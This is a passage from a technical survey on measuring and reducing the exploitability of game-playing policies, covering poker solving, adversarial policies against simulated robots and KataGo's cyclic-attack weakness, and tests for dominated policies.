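If the kicker and the keeper both toss coins, the best kicker scores 80% against that keeper and the best keeper holds that kicker to 75%. The exploitability of the pair is half the difference, or 2.5 points. Some papers don't halve the difference and call the result *NashConv*, so their figure for the same policies is twice as large. When the exploitability is 0, the pair is a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

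Exploitability is a crude measure in games like chess. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, point out that a strong chess program that loses to one line of play is just as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs to find a winning line. By that standard, KataGo is much stronger than a program that resigns, even if adversaries can beat both nearly every time.

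A policy with zero exploitability also does not necessarily do well against weak players, and exploiting them without giving up that guarantee is a separate problem. The even mixture in rock-paper-scissors is unexploitable, yet it only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock. An unexploitable policy can do better in poker, because some mistakes lose money against any sound opponent. Timbers and colleagues matched a nearly unexploitable program against a weak one trained by reinforcement learning. In Leduc poker, a toy game with six cards, the stronger program won about 30% of what a best response could have won. In the bluffing game Liar's Dice, the figure was 87%.

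### Solving a poker game

The best example of a nearly unexploitable policy in a game people actually play is Cepheus, which plays heads-up limit Texas hold'em. In this two-player form of poker, bet sizes are fixed, and each player has two private cards and shares up to five more with the opponent. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) introduced the policy. The game has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points, far too many to write out a payoff table and solve it like the penalty kick.

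They used a form of *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), in which two learners play each other over and over. A learner's *regret* is the payoff it missed compared with the best single policy in hindsight. Suppose that after many rounds the first player's average payoff is u, and that each learner's regret per round is at most ε. Let π̄ and ν̄ be the averages of the policies that the two used. Then

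- max over π of J(π, ν̄) ≤ u + ε, because no fixed policy would have earned the first player much more
- min over ν of J(π̄, ν) ≥ u − ε, because no fixed policy would have cost the first player much more.

The maximum in the first line is at least v for any ν̄, so u is at least v − ε. The second line then shows that π̄ guarantees at least v − 2ε. As the regret per round shrinks towards 0, the average policy approaches a minimax policy.

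But there are far too many policies to track regret for each one. Even Leduc poker, with 288 decision points, has more than 10⁸⁶ unmixed policies. CFR instead tracks regret separately at each decision point. For each action, it keeps a running total of how much more the player would have won by always choosing that action there. It weights each round by the probability that the cards and the opponent's play would lead to that point if the player were trying to reach it, hence the word "counterfactual". In the next round, the player chooses each action that has a positive total with probability proportional to that total. If the totals are −3 for folding, 2 for calling and 6 for raising, the player never folds, calls a quarter of the time and raises three quarters of the time. These totals put an upper limit on the regret of the whole policy, so it's enough to keep each total growing slowly.

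Bowling and colleagues used a variant, CFR+, that resets negative totals to 0. An action that has looked bad for a thousand rounds can then return as soon as it becomes useful, because its total doesn't have to climb back from far below 0. A cluster with 4,800 processor cores took 68.5 days to complete 1,579 rounds, each covering the entire game, and the results took up 10.9 terabytes of disk space after compression.

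Cepheus's final policy has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game. The big blind is the compulsory bet that one player makes before the cards are dealt, and folding every hand loses 750 thousandths of it per game on average. Cepheus guarantees an average profit of at least 87.7 thousandths per game as the dealer, and limits an opposing dealer to at most 89.7. The value of the game to the dealer must lie between these figures, which settles an old question by showing that the dealer has the advantage. A non-dealer who loses an average of 87 thousandths per game may therefore be playing perfectly.

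Strictly speaking, an exploitability of 0.986 isn't a solution. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved, by which they mean that a human lifetime is too short to tell the difference. Imagine a perfect opponent who plays 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million games. The result of a single game has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so luck alone could easily move the average over that lifetime by

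1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds.

Bad luck exceeds 1.64 standard deviations about one time in 20, so an opponent that gains less than a thousandth of a big blind per game would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of finishing behind after all those years. This standard is arbitrary but sensible for a game of chance.

Cepheus doesn't adapt to its opponents, but it still won 170 thousandths of a big blind per game from visitors to its website, according to the extended version of *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017). The same article compares earlier programs, in thousandths of a big blind per game:

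| Program | Exploitability | Average loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| **Hyperborean 2008** | 266.8 | 22.5 |
| **Hyperborean 2009** | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| **Hyperborean 2010** | 135.4 | 10.8 |
| **Hyperborean 2011** | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| **CFR-BR 2012** | 37.1 | 9.2 |
| **Cepheus 2014** | 0.986 | 0 |

The 2009 program had better match results than the 2008 one but did much worse in the worst case. Its developers had solved the game in separate pieces, which let them model each piece in more detail but removed any guarantee about the whole. Even a match against Cepheus, an almost perfect opponent, doesn't reveal this problem, because Cepheus doesn't search for weaknesses.

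### Exact measurement

Calculating exploitability exactly requires a true best response. A program can find one by working backwards through the game and choosing, at each of the attacker's decisions, the action with the highest expected payoff given what the victim might be holding. Timbers and colleagues put the time for Leduc poker at 30 millionths of a second. Researchers long thought limit hold'em was too large for this calculation, until a faster method was found in 2011. No-limit hold'em, in which players can bet any number of their chips, has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, which makes the calculation impossible.

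Researchers have therefore often used toy games to test policies trained by deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. Results from these games can be misleading. In *BluffJAX* (2026), a neural-network version of CFR nearly reaches an equilibrium in Kuhn poker, which has three cards and 12 decision points, but struggles in Leduc poker. Rudolph and colleagues argue that toy games also test the wrong skill, because they reward getting the probabilities exactly right in a few recurring situations, whereas a large game requires decent play in a vast number of situations that never came up in training.

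They responded by writing fast, exact calculations for measuring policies in five larger games, including Dark Hex and a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves. Each game has between 6 and 27 million decision points, and measuring a policy takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds. They then trained policies with seven algorithms in 7,000 runs. Some of the algorithms come from game theory and either adapt CFR or repeatedly train best responses to earlier policies. Others are general-purpose methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which adjusts a policy in small steps towards actions that earned more. Many researchers had dismissed PPO for games with hidden information.

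Surprisingly, the general-purpose methods were the least exploitable overall, but this doesn't show that the game-theoretic ideas are wrong. Rudolph and colleagues tested only one algorithm from each of the main game-theoretic families, and four of their five games are rather alike. They also stopped each run after 10 million steps, when preliminary experiments suggested that exploitability was still falling for every algorithm. In Dark Hex, one of the game-theoretic algorithms reached an exact equilibrium in some runs and failed in others that differed only in the random seed. Low measured exploitability in one trained policy therefore doesn't show that the same training procedure will reliably produce policies that are as hard to exploit.

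In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Farina (2026) improved on PPO by more than 15%. A policy usually becomes less random as it learns a one-player task, but in a game like poker it has to stay random. The randomness of its later choices then makes it harder to tell whether an earlier action was good. Fan and Farina's method averages over those later choices instead of relying on the ones the policy happened to make.

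They could measure this improvement exactly only in mid-sized games. In no-limit hold'em they had to rely on matches, and they reported that their policy beat Slumbot, a strong poker program. But an earlier version of Slumbot turned out to be extremely exploitable, so beating Slumbot is weak evidence that the new policy doesn't share this weakness.

### Lower bounds in large games

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, exposed that weakness without finding a best response. Any attack sets an upper limit on a policy's worst-case payoff, and so a lower bound on its exploitability. Because poker players alternate positions, the game's value is 0 and the bound is the attacker's average winnings.

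The *local best response* attacker has access to the victim's policy and tracks the probability of each of the 1,326 two-card hands the victim might hold. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule each time the victim acts. For example, if the victim raises with a pair of aces twice as often as with a pair of twos, a raise doubles the odds of aces relative to twos. The attacker then picks the action with the highest expected winnings, under the crude assumption that the victim will either fold immediately or play on with no further bets from either player.

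This was enough to beat every competition program tested by more than 3.18 big blinds per hand, whereas those programs would have lost 0.75 per hand by folding every time. In the 2016 competition, the top three had finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of each other. Most of the losses came from treating similar hands as identical to make the game small enough to solve. Act1, the least exploitable of the programs, had lost to Slumbot in the competition.

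A small lower bound is much harder to interpret. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but considered only a few bet sizes. When they restricted the attacker to the same bets, the attacker lost 0.536 big blinds per hand, although a true best response under that restriction would have won 0.09. When they let the attacker choose from 56 actions in the last two betting rounds, it won 2.4. More freedom doesn't always help a greedy attacker. Against one of the competition programs, the attacker won 0.6 big blinds per hand when it could bet from the start and 5.1 when it had to wait for the third round, because it made large early bets before it had learned enough about the victim's cards.

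Timbers and colleagues replaced the poker-specific rule with a neural network that learns to attack a frozen victim and searches possible continuations. In small games, where they could compute the exact answer, it found 93% of a trained policy's NashConv in Leduc and 97% in Liar's Dice. These results are good, but they took 150 seconds for a Leduc policy that an exact calculation handles in microseconds, and the percentages may not hold in games too large to check. In a simplified no-limit hold'em, the learned attacker found 99% of the exploitability of a player who acts at random, compared with 65% for the local best response. Against a player who always calls, the learned attacker found only 69%, compared with 99% for the local best response.

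Timbers and colleagues got more ambiguous results against chess and Go programs. Their attacker beat a chess program from early in its training but not later versions. The later versions may have been more robust, but Timbers and colleagues suspect that the attacker never won and so had nothing to learn from. In Go, the attacker beat a strong program however much search the victim used, though it took longer to find the weakness when the victim searched more. The attack relied on the scoring rules for computer Go, which count stones that human players would agree to remove. The victim would have won the same games under human rules, so the measured exploitability is specific to the computer rules.

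Recent work still finds that policies that seem sound can lose to an attacker trained against them. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a PPO attacker eventually wins more than half its games against the policies from every method tested, including methods designed for two-player games. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) describes a Pokémon agent that is competitive against fixed opponents but loses to a local best response in every mode of play. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports more encouraging results for Solly, a program that plays the bidding game Liar's Poker. Attackers found Solly harder to exploit as its training went on, but the paper describes their winnings as only a lower bound on how exploitable it is. Solly may therefore have become more robust, or its remaining weaknesses may have become harder for that kind of attacker to find.

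Training several attackers and reporting the most successful one gives a tighter bound. *NashDreamer* (2026) does this with ten attackers for each policy in the card game Goofspiel and a small version of Battleship. Averaging over the ten gives smaller numbers throughout. In one case, in two of ten training runs, the average attacker did worse than the policies under test did against each other. A true best response can't do worse, because it could always copy the policy it replaces, but comparing attackers with this baseline catches only the most obvious failures.

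## How an adversary is trained against a fixed policy

Attackers used to measure exploitability in large games usually learn by playing against a victim with a fixed policy. Gleave's team attacked the runner in You Shall Not Pass this way, and most later attacks use the same method.

### From two players to one

In a Markov game, the transition function T(s, a, b) depends on the victim's action a as well as the adversary's action b. While the victim is still learning, the same b can lead to different results from one week to the next, because the victim's choice of a keeps changing. Once its developers freeze its policy π, the victim's action in state s always comes from the same distribution, π(· | s). Gleave and colleagues therefore treat the victim as part of the environment. The adversary then faces a new transition function and a new reward function:

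T_α(s, b) = T(s, a, b)

R′_α(s, b, s′) = R_α(s, a, b, s′)

Here a is a random draw from π(· | s), R_α is the adversary's reward in the original game, and s′ is the next state. The victim's action is no longer an input to either function. Averaging over it gives the probability that the adversary reaches s′ by taking action b:

Σ over a of π(a | s) × (probability of s′ under T(s, a, b)).

Suppose that in some state the runner steps left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, and that the blocker trips the runner by diving to the same side. Diving to the runner's left then works 90% of the time. The blocker can learn this by trial and error, much as it would learn that part of the floor is slippery, without knowing the runner's goal.

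What remains is a *Markov decision process*, a problem with one player and fixed rules. This is easier than the original game. An adversary that sees the whole state gains nothing by randomising, since nobody is left to exploit a predictable choice, and it can keep improving against a target that doesn't move. (If the victim has a memory, as the sumo wrestlers do, the contents of that memory become part of the state, and the adversary can't see them.)

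An attacker who knows the simulator's physics perfectly doesn't know T_α, because it also depends on the victim's unknown policy. The attacker therefore can't calculate a best response and has to learn one by reinforcement learning, which requires only playing against the victim many times.

### Robots that fall over

Gleave and colleagues used PPO to train each adversary from a random network for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train its victim. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores. They trained five adversaries per victim, each with a different random seed, and tested the best one over 1,000 games.

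The blocker that won 86% of its games against the runner never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner then fell over without being touched. The adversarial goalie in the penalty shootout didn't stand up either. In sumo, where falling over loses the match, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best normal opponents won.

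To test whether the runner fails simply because it has never seen a blocker on the floor, Gleave's team tried two other strange opponents, one that moved its joints at random and one that applied no force. Each won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo, so unfamiliar behaviour isn't enough to beat those victims. The result is less clear in the penalty shootout, where the same two opponents won 30% to 50% of games.

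The adversarial blocker seems to win by putting its body in positions that make the runner's network choose bad actions. A runner that can't see the blocker beats it 99% of the time, so the blocker isn't winning through skill or by getting in the way. It learns these positions over 20 million steps of training, whereas random movement almost never produces them.

If an adversary wins by manipulating what the victim observes, it should do better when it controls more of the observation, because it has more combinations to try. Gleave's team tested this in sumo with two kinds of robot. A humanoid's joint positions contribute 24 numbers to its opponent's observation, and those of a four-legged "ant" contribute 15. The adversary won far less often in the ant matches. This fits the hypothesis, and researchers have found the same pattern in image classifiers. But a four-legged robot is also harder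 to topple than a two-legged one, which might protect it whatever it observes, so comparing these two body types can't show which explanation is right.

The team also recorded the outputs of two layers of the victims' networks at each step, 128 numbers in all, and fitted a statistical model to the outputs from games against a normal opponent. Under this model, the outputs from games against the adversary were the least likely, and those from games against the random opponent were only slightly more likely. The adversary and the random opponent both push the network into states that are rare in normal play, yet the random opponent nearly always loses in two of the three games. The analysis describes what happens in the network during an attack, but it doesn't explain why the resulting actions are so bad.

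### Attacking KataGo

The robots were no better than people at running or wrestling, so a much stronger policy might have been free of such weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, KataGo runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*. It repeatedly follows a line of promising moves until it reaches a position it hasn't examined, evaluates that position with the network, and updates its estimates for the moves that led there. Each repetition is called a *visit*. With no search, KataGo plays like a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that it becomes superhuman at about 128 visits per move.

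The adversary trained against KataGo had more access than the robots' adversaries did. It could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of KataGo, which is open source, has this much access.

KataGo normally learns from both sides of games against itself. Wang's team instead played the adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained the adversary only on its own turns. Training on KataGo's turns as well would have taught the adversary to imitate KataGo.

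The adversary's tree search also differs from the one used in self-play, where a program can predict its opponent's moves with its own network because the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary's search instead draws the victim's replies from KataGo's network, so it favours moves that work against KataGo, including ones that most other opponents would refute. This model of the victim leaves out KataGo's own search. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search each time the victim is to move, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits. Against KataGo at 8 visits, an early adversary won 15% of games with the simpler model and 88% with the more accurate one.

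An untrained network loses every game to KataGo and learns little about how to win, so the main adversary followed a curriculum of 28 stages. It began against one of KataGo's earliest and smallest networks, with no search, and moved on once it won more than half its games. After ten more networks it reached the strongest one, and from there the victim's search increased in steps from 2 visits to 131,072. In these later stages, the adversary had to win 75% of its games to advance.

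The team's first adversary, which had a shorter curriculum, found a trick with passing. Under the computer rules, territory doesn't count for KataGo if enemy stones are still standing in it when two passes end the game. KataGo, playing without search, passed too early in nearly every game. On average, its network predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. This adversary cost only 0.13% as much computing as KataGo. It stopped working once the team forbade early passes, so they trained a second adversary against the patched program. These are the second adversary's results against the original KataGo:

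| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| **No search** | 100% | 1,000 |
| **4,096** | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| **1 million** | 82% | 50 |
| **10 million** | 72% | 50 |

At 10 million visits, one move takes over an hour on good home hardware. The adversary used only 600 visits, and more visits didn't help. Its training took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's, mostly because the later victims searched so much. A version from about halfway through training won 94% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

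### The ring

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling all its *liberties*, the empty points next to it. The second adversary starts by placing a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring and captures it by filling its liberties. This is called the *cyclic attack* because of the ring.

An expert on the team analysed one game in which the adversary placed the first stones of the trap at move 20 and began to surround the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. The expert thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found a saving move. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of such a game, and often falls only one move before the capture.

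People can copy the attack. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (FAR.AI, 2023) describes how Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot on the KGS Go server, with no computer help during play. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would normally make a professional unbeatable.

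The trained adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. The adversary had also never played either one, and its search assumed that it was facing KataGo. Attackers who adapted the idea did better. According to *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, cyclic attacks also work against Sai, Golaxy and FineArt.

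The adversary beats KataGo, which beats the best professionals, but it is a poor Go player. A novice on the team beat the adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. On KGS it played more than 2,300 games against the public and was ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Its search treated these human opponents as if they were KataGo, which probably weakened its play, though Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have changed much.

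David Wu, who created KataGo, has a plausible explanation for the blind spot. Each layer of the network passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. To count the liberties of a large group, the network may therefore add up running totals from stone to stone. This gives the right answer if the group has ends, but in a ring the network can count the same liberties many times. It would then judge the ring to be much safer than it is.

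Two of the team's findings support at least part of Wu's explanation. Breaking a ring by moving or recolouring one or two stones barely affected the real state of the game, but it dramatically changed many KataGo versions' evaluations of the position. Inside the network, breaking the ring mainly affected a few channels in the 26th of about 40 layers. However, a program built on a transformer, a type of network that doesn't restrict information to neighbouring points, has the same weakness. FAR.AI's *Beyond the Board* suggests that the cause may lie in self-play or in the game itself. Wu's explanation could still be right about KataGo, but it can't be the whole reason Go programs misjudge rings.

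### Why strong players have weak spots

Average results reveal very little about a rare weakness. Suppose a program wins 90% of games without a large ring and 3% of games with one, and that rings appear in one game in a thousand. Its overall win rate is

0.999 × 90% + 0.001 × 3% = 89.91%.

Fixing the flaw completely would raise the win rate in ordinary training by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so ordinary training provides almost no signal for fixing it. An adversary that creates a ring in every game lowers the win rate to 3%. These win rates are invented, but the low frequency of rings is plausible, since Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games.

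Self-play makes the problem worse because both players misjudge the same positions. A copy of KataGo that evaluates a ring as safe does not attack it, so the other copy never loses a ring or learns to defend one. The adversary started from a random network partly so that it would explore different strategies.

Self-play can also leave the robots with a pair of policies that neither player can improve by small changes, even though a completely different opponent would easily beat one of them. Gleave and colleagues point out that an adversary starting from a random network will probably end up far from the victim's usual training partner. The 86% win rate shows that the runner and its normal blocker weren't in equilibrium, since the blocker's side could do much better by switching policies.

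Getting stronger can make a policy easier to attack. Partway through training, the Go adversary began to win consistently against KataGo's newest network playing without search, while its win rate against a very early network fell. The team's expert doubts that the early network was any better at detecting the threat. When far ahead, it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the threatened group. A program that learns not to waste moves will win more games on average, but it loses this accidental protection.

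Searching further ahead helps KataGo. Wang's team took ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move at 1,600 visits, and at 500,000 visits it chose a winning move in eight of them. But the adversary had also trained against deeper searches, and it learned to set traps that KataGo had to look further ahead to see. The capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game when the victim used little search, and 8.4 moves after it when the victim used 10 million visits. The team then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits. With a billion visits, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

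### Attackers outside the two-player contest

Freezing the other players also works when there are more than two. To attack Solly, the Liar's Poker program, *Beyond Reasoning* trains a separate attacker for each position in the bidding order. The attacker doesn't have to be a contestant. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystanders, which were units belonging to neither army in battles from the video game StarCraft II and other cars on the road in a driving simulator. All other agents kept a fixed policy.

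The bystanders have no access to the victims' reward and observe only part of the scene. At the end of each episode, they receive a signal showing whether the victims succeeded. Peng and colleagues therefore trained a network with memory to estimate how much each step contributed to the final result, requiring the estimates to add up to that result. The victims' win rate fell from 95% to 8% in a battle between two teams of eight soldiers, from 100% to 12% on a highway, and from 72% to 28% at an intersection. It isn't clear how much of each drop is due to weaknesses in the victims' policies. Three hostile cars can block even a perfect driver on a highway, so measuring those weaknesses would require knowing how well the best possible driver would do against the same cars.

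In cooperative games, the usual attack is useless because an adversary that shares the victim's reward can bring it to zero by doing nothing, whatever the victim does. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) therefore allows only adversaries that would play well with some possible partner. In a coin-collecting game, one victim earned 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with such an adversary. The victim relied on the two players always moving around each other clockwise, which is a real weakness because a sensible partner might well go the other way.

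Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, gives the attacker much more power by letting it delete some of the victim's legal moves before each decision. In a 40-card version of Leduc poker, the victim lost an average of 0.09 per hand with all its moves available, 0.63 when moves disappeared at random and 3.00 when a trained attacker chose which to delete. In a chase on a small grid, always deleting "up" did no harm because the victim found another route, but an attacker that chose a different move to delete at each position turned the victim's average result from a gain into a loss. The victims kept learning during the attack, so their losses came from playing a worse game rather than from having a frozen policy. These losses are therefore weak evidence of how well the same policies would resist an opponent who has to follow the original rules.

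Other work keeps the original rules but changes how the attacker learns. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a language model writes the attacker's reward function, and training concentrates on the moments when a mistake would hurt the victim most. The attacker affects the victim only through its own moves, as in the robot experiments, but it also sees everything the victim observes. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a person plays against a real four-legged robot, with one side trying to reach a line and the other defending it. Each of the robot's policies plays ten rounds in each role. A person may come up with tactics that no simulation includes, but ten rounds can easily miss a rare weakness. Even a policy that won all ten rounds in one role could have a true loss rate as high as 26% in that role, at 95% confidence. By comparison, the adversary that beat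 KataGo needed about a million games of training.

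## Defending a given policy against known adversaries

Developers who find an adversary that beats their policy usually want to repair the policy rather than start again, ideally without making it worse against any opponent. Given a policy π, Volodin's second black box would return a policy π′ that weakly dominates it, meaning that π′ never does worse than π and does better against at least one opponent. The new policy may still lose to most opponents. For example, if the original runner in You Shall Not Pass wins 14% of its games against an adversary, a runner that won 15% against that adversary and did exactly as well as before against every other blocker would weakly dominate the original.

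### A test for finite games

If a game has finitely many policies, a computer can check whether such a π′ exists by solving a *linear program*, which means maximising a weighted sum of unknown numbers under constraints that are also weighted sums. Here the unknowns are the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ with which a mixed policy plays each of the victim's unmixed policies π₁, …, πₙ. The mixed policy's gain over π against an opponent ν is

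g(ν) = p₁J(π₁, ν) + … + pₙJ(πₙ, ν) − J(π, ν).

The test, as Conitzer and Sandholm give it in *Complexity of (Iterated) Dominance* (2005), is to

- maximise the sum of g(ν) over all unmixed opponents ν
- subject to g(ν) ≥ 0 for each of them, with probabilities that are at least 0 and add up to 1.

Keeping π satisfies the constraints with a total gain of 0. If the maximum is positive, the solution does better than π against at least one opponent and no worse against the others, so it dominates π. If the maximum is 0, no policy dominates π. The computation takes polynomial time in the size of the payoff table. π may be a mixed policy.

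For example, take the runner that wins 30% against a charging blocker and 80% against a waiting one when it sprints, and 70% and 40% when it swerves. Suppose it can also jog, which wins 45% and 50%. Sprinting doesn't dominate jogging, because it does worse against a charging blocker, and swerving does worse against a waiting one. But if the runner sprints with probability p and swerves otherwise, its gains over jogging are

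- 30p + 70(1 − p) − 45 = 25 − 40p against a charging blocker
- 80p + 40(1 − p) − 50 = 40p − 10 against a waiting blocker.

When p is between ¼ and ⅝, neither gain is negative and the two add up to 15 points, so the runner never has a reason to jog. The program doesn't determine which of these mixtures to use instead, although they range from winning 60% and 50% at p = ¼ to winning 45% and 65% at p = ⅝.

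Using the black box a second time would achieve nothing, because no policy dominates the program's solution. A policy that did would also satisfy the constraints and have a larger total gain, so the solution wouldn't have been the maximum.

The example needs a mixture because jogging wins a middling share of games against each blocker. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that if every payoff is 0 or 1 and a mixture dominates an unmixed policy, then another unmixed policy also dominates it. This result applies to Go with a half-point komi, provided neither player randomises.

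In games with many moves, the table can become too large to use, because the number of policies can grow exponentially with the number of positions. Ganzfried (2025), in *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games*, avoids the table by testing single actions. An action is dominated if the player has some way of avoiding it that does better on average against every opponent who allows play to reach that point. Suppose a coin toss that the player can't see decides whether one action earns 100 or −100, while the other always earns −50. The second action is dominated because the first is better on average whatever the opponent does, even though it sometimes turns out worse. Ganzfried's algorithm runs in polynomial time in the size of the game tree, for two-player games in which the players forget nothing and see each other's actions. That is a great improvement on the table, but the tree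 for two simulated humanoids is still far too large.

For some large games, one can reason from the rules instead. Suppose KataGo loses to its adversary from a position that it could win by force. A policy that plays the forced win from that position onwards, but is otherwise identical to KataGo's, dominates the old one, because it wins every game that reaches the position and plays all other games exactly as before. The expert who analysed the cyclic attack thought that, until move 189 of one game, KataGo could still have saved its ring and won. If so, the perfect repair that Volodin asked for exists in Go, though finding it for every such position would mean solving large parts of the game.

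### Policies that can't be improved for free

Pearce, in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (1984), found another test for whether a policy is dominated. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) states the result for two-player games with finitely many policies. An unmixed policy is weakly dominated exactly when it is not a best response to any mixed opponent that plays all its policies with positive probability.

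For one direction, let π be a best response to an opponent that plays each ν with probability q(ν) > 0, and suppose that π′ dominated π. Then π′ would do at least as well as π in every term of the sum Σ q(ν)J(π, ν) and better in at least one, so its total would be higher. No policy has a higher total than a best response, so π is undominated.

If the blocker charges half the time, sprinting and swerving each win 55% of the time and jogging wins 47.5%. Sprinting, swerving and every mixture of the two are best responses to this blocker, so no strategy dominates any of them. Jogging is not a best response to any mixture the blocker can play.

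The mixture has to include every opponent because a policy can be a best response to one opponent and still be dominated. For example, the runner might win 70% of the time by feinting against a charging blocker and 80% against a waiting one, while sprinting also wins 80% against the waiting blocker but less than 70% against the charging one. Sprinting is then a best response to a blocker that always waits, but feinting is strictly better if the blocker charges even one time in a hundred.

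The other direction follows from the linear program. Solving it also gives a multiplier y(ν) ≥ 0 for each constraint, which measures how fast the maximum would rise if that constraint were relaxed. By a standard theorem about linear programs, dropping the constraints and maximising the sum of (1 + y(ν))g(ν) gives the same maximum. If that maximum is 0, no policy does better than π on average against an opponent that plays each ν with probability proportional to 1 + y(ν). Each weight is at least 1, so every opponent has positive probability, as Pearce's result requires. Solving the program therefore either produces a policy that dominates π or proves that none exists.

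With several opponents, the result still holds if they can coordinate their random choices. *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) states it in this form.

Making a policy harder to exploit may therefore make it do worse against some opponents. A runner who sprints half the time and swerves half the time is guaranteed a win rate of only 50%, while sprinting three times in eight guarantees 55%. But switching to the second mixture lowers the runner's win rate against a waiting blocker from 60% to 55%. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how often the runner will meet each blocker and how much it matters if an adversary finds the weakness.

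Volodin suggests settling such trade-offs by giving each opponent a weight c(ν) between 0 and 1, based on how much the victim should care about it, and maximising the sum of c(ν)J(π, ν). Pearce's argument shows that the resulting policy is undominated if all the weights are positive. Conversely, every undominated policy in a finite game maximises this sum for some choice of positive weights. The formula by itself therefore rules out only dominated policies, and the choice among the others depends on the weights. In practice, training gives zero weight to opponents that nobody has found yet.

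### Every computable environment

No policy dominates any other when the set of opponents is wide enough. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, consider a player who might face any environment that a computer program can simulate. An *environment* responds to each of the player's actions with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Every policy is undominated in this setting, which they call *Pareto optimal*.

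To prove this, suppose that π′ dominates π. The two policies must then choose different actions after some sequence of actions and observations that is possible under both. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" for π that reproduces this sequence. If the player then does what π would do, the reward is 1 at every step from then on, and otherwise it is 0 forever. π earns more than π′ in this environment, which contradicts the assumption.

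The difference can be large. With a discount factor of 0.99, if the policies first differ at the 100th step, π′ misses 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%, of the highest possible total reward. The environment is also very simple, since it has to store only one finite sequence and one action. It is therefore computable even if π isn't, and the problem remains even if the set is restricted to environments with finitely many states. The original proof covers policies that don't randomise, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the theorem to all policies.

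The theorem undermined an earlier argument for AIXI, an idealised and uncomputable agent that maximises its expected reward over a weighted mixture of all computable environments. In 2002 Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that no policy dominates one that is optimal for such a mixture. The proof uses the same weighted-average argument as the easy half of Pearce's result. This property turned out to be no reason to prefer AIXI, since a policy that always picks the same action has it too.

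A strategy can still be dominant in a fixed game, where the rules determine what each action can earn. If a painting is worth $100 to a bidder in a second-price auction, bidding $100 dominates bidding $120. A computable environment could pay $1,000 to anyone who bids $120, but rival bidders can't, because they can only choose their own bids.

Some opponents in a real game can act as buddies. For example, a blocker that lies down if the runner leads with its left foot, and otherwise defends as well as it can, is a buddy to every runner that leads with its left foot. But an opponent can be a buddy only while it still has some control over the result. If the runner is one step from the finish line and the blocker is flat on its back far behind, no blocker can reward the runner for falling over. A policy that falls over there is dominated by one that takes the last step and otherwise plays the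 same way. Adversaries that win without touching the victim may well be exploiting mistakes of this kind. If so, the victim could be repaired without doing worse against any opponent, even if nobody knows how to train the repaired policy.

### Blind and retrained runners

Gleave's team tried two ways of protecting the runner in You Shall Not Pass. One was to hide the blocker from it. The "masked" runner uses the same network as the original, but instead of the blocker's actual joint positions it always receives a typical starting position. The other was *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing policy further. At the start of each game, the program chose at random between the normal blocker and the adversary, and the runner learned from playing against it. These are approximate win rates for the runners, calculated from the blockers' win rates that Gleave and colleagues report:

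| | Normal blocker | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| **Original runner** | 53% | 14% |
| **Masked runner** | 22% | 99% |
| **Runner fine-tuned on both** | 43% | 90% |

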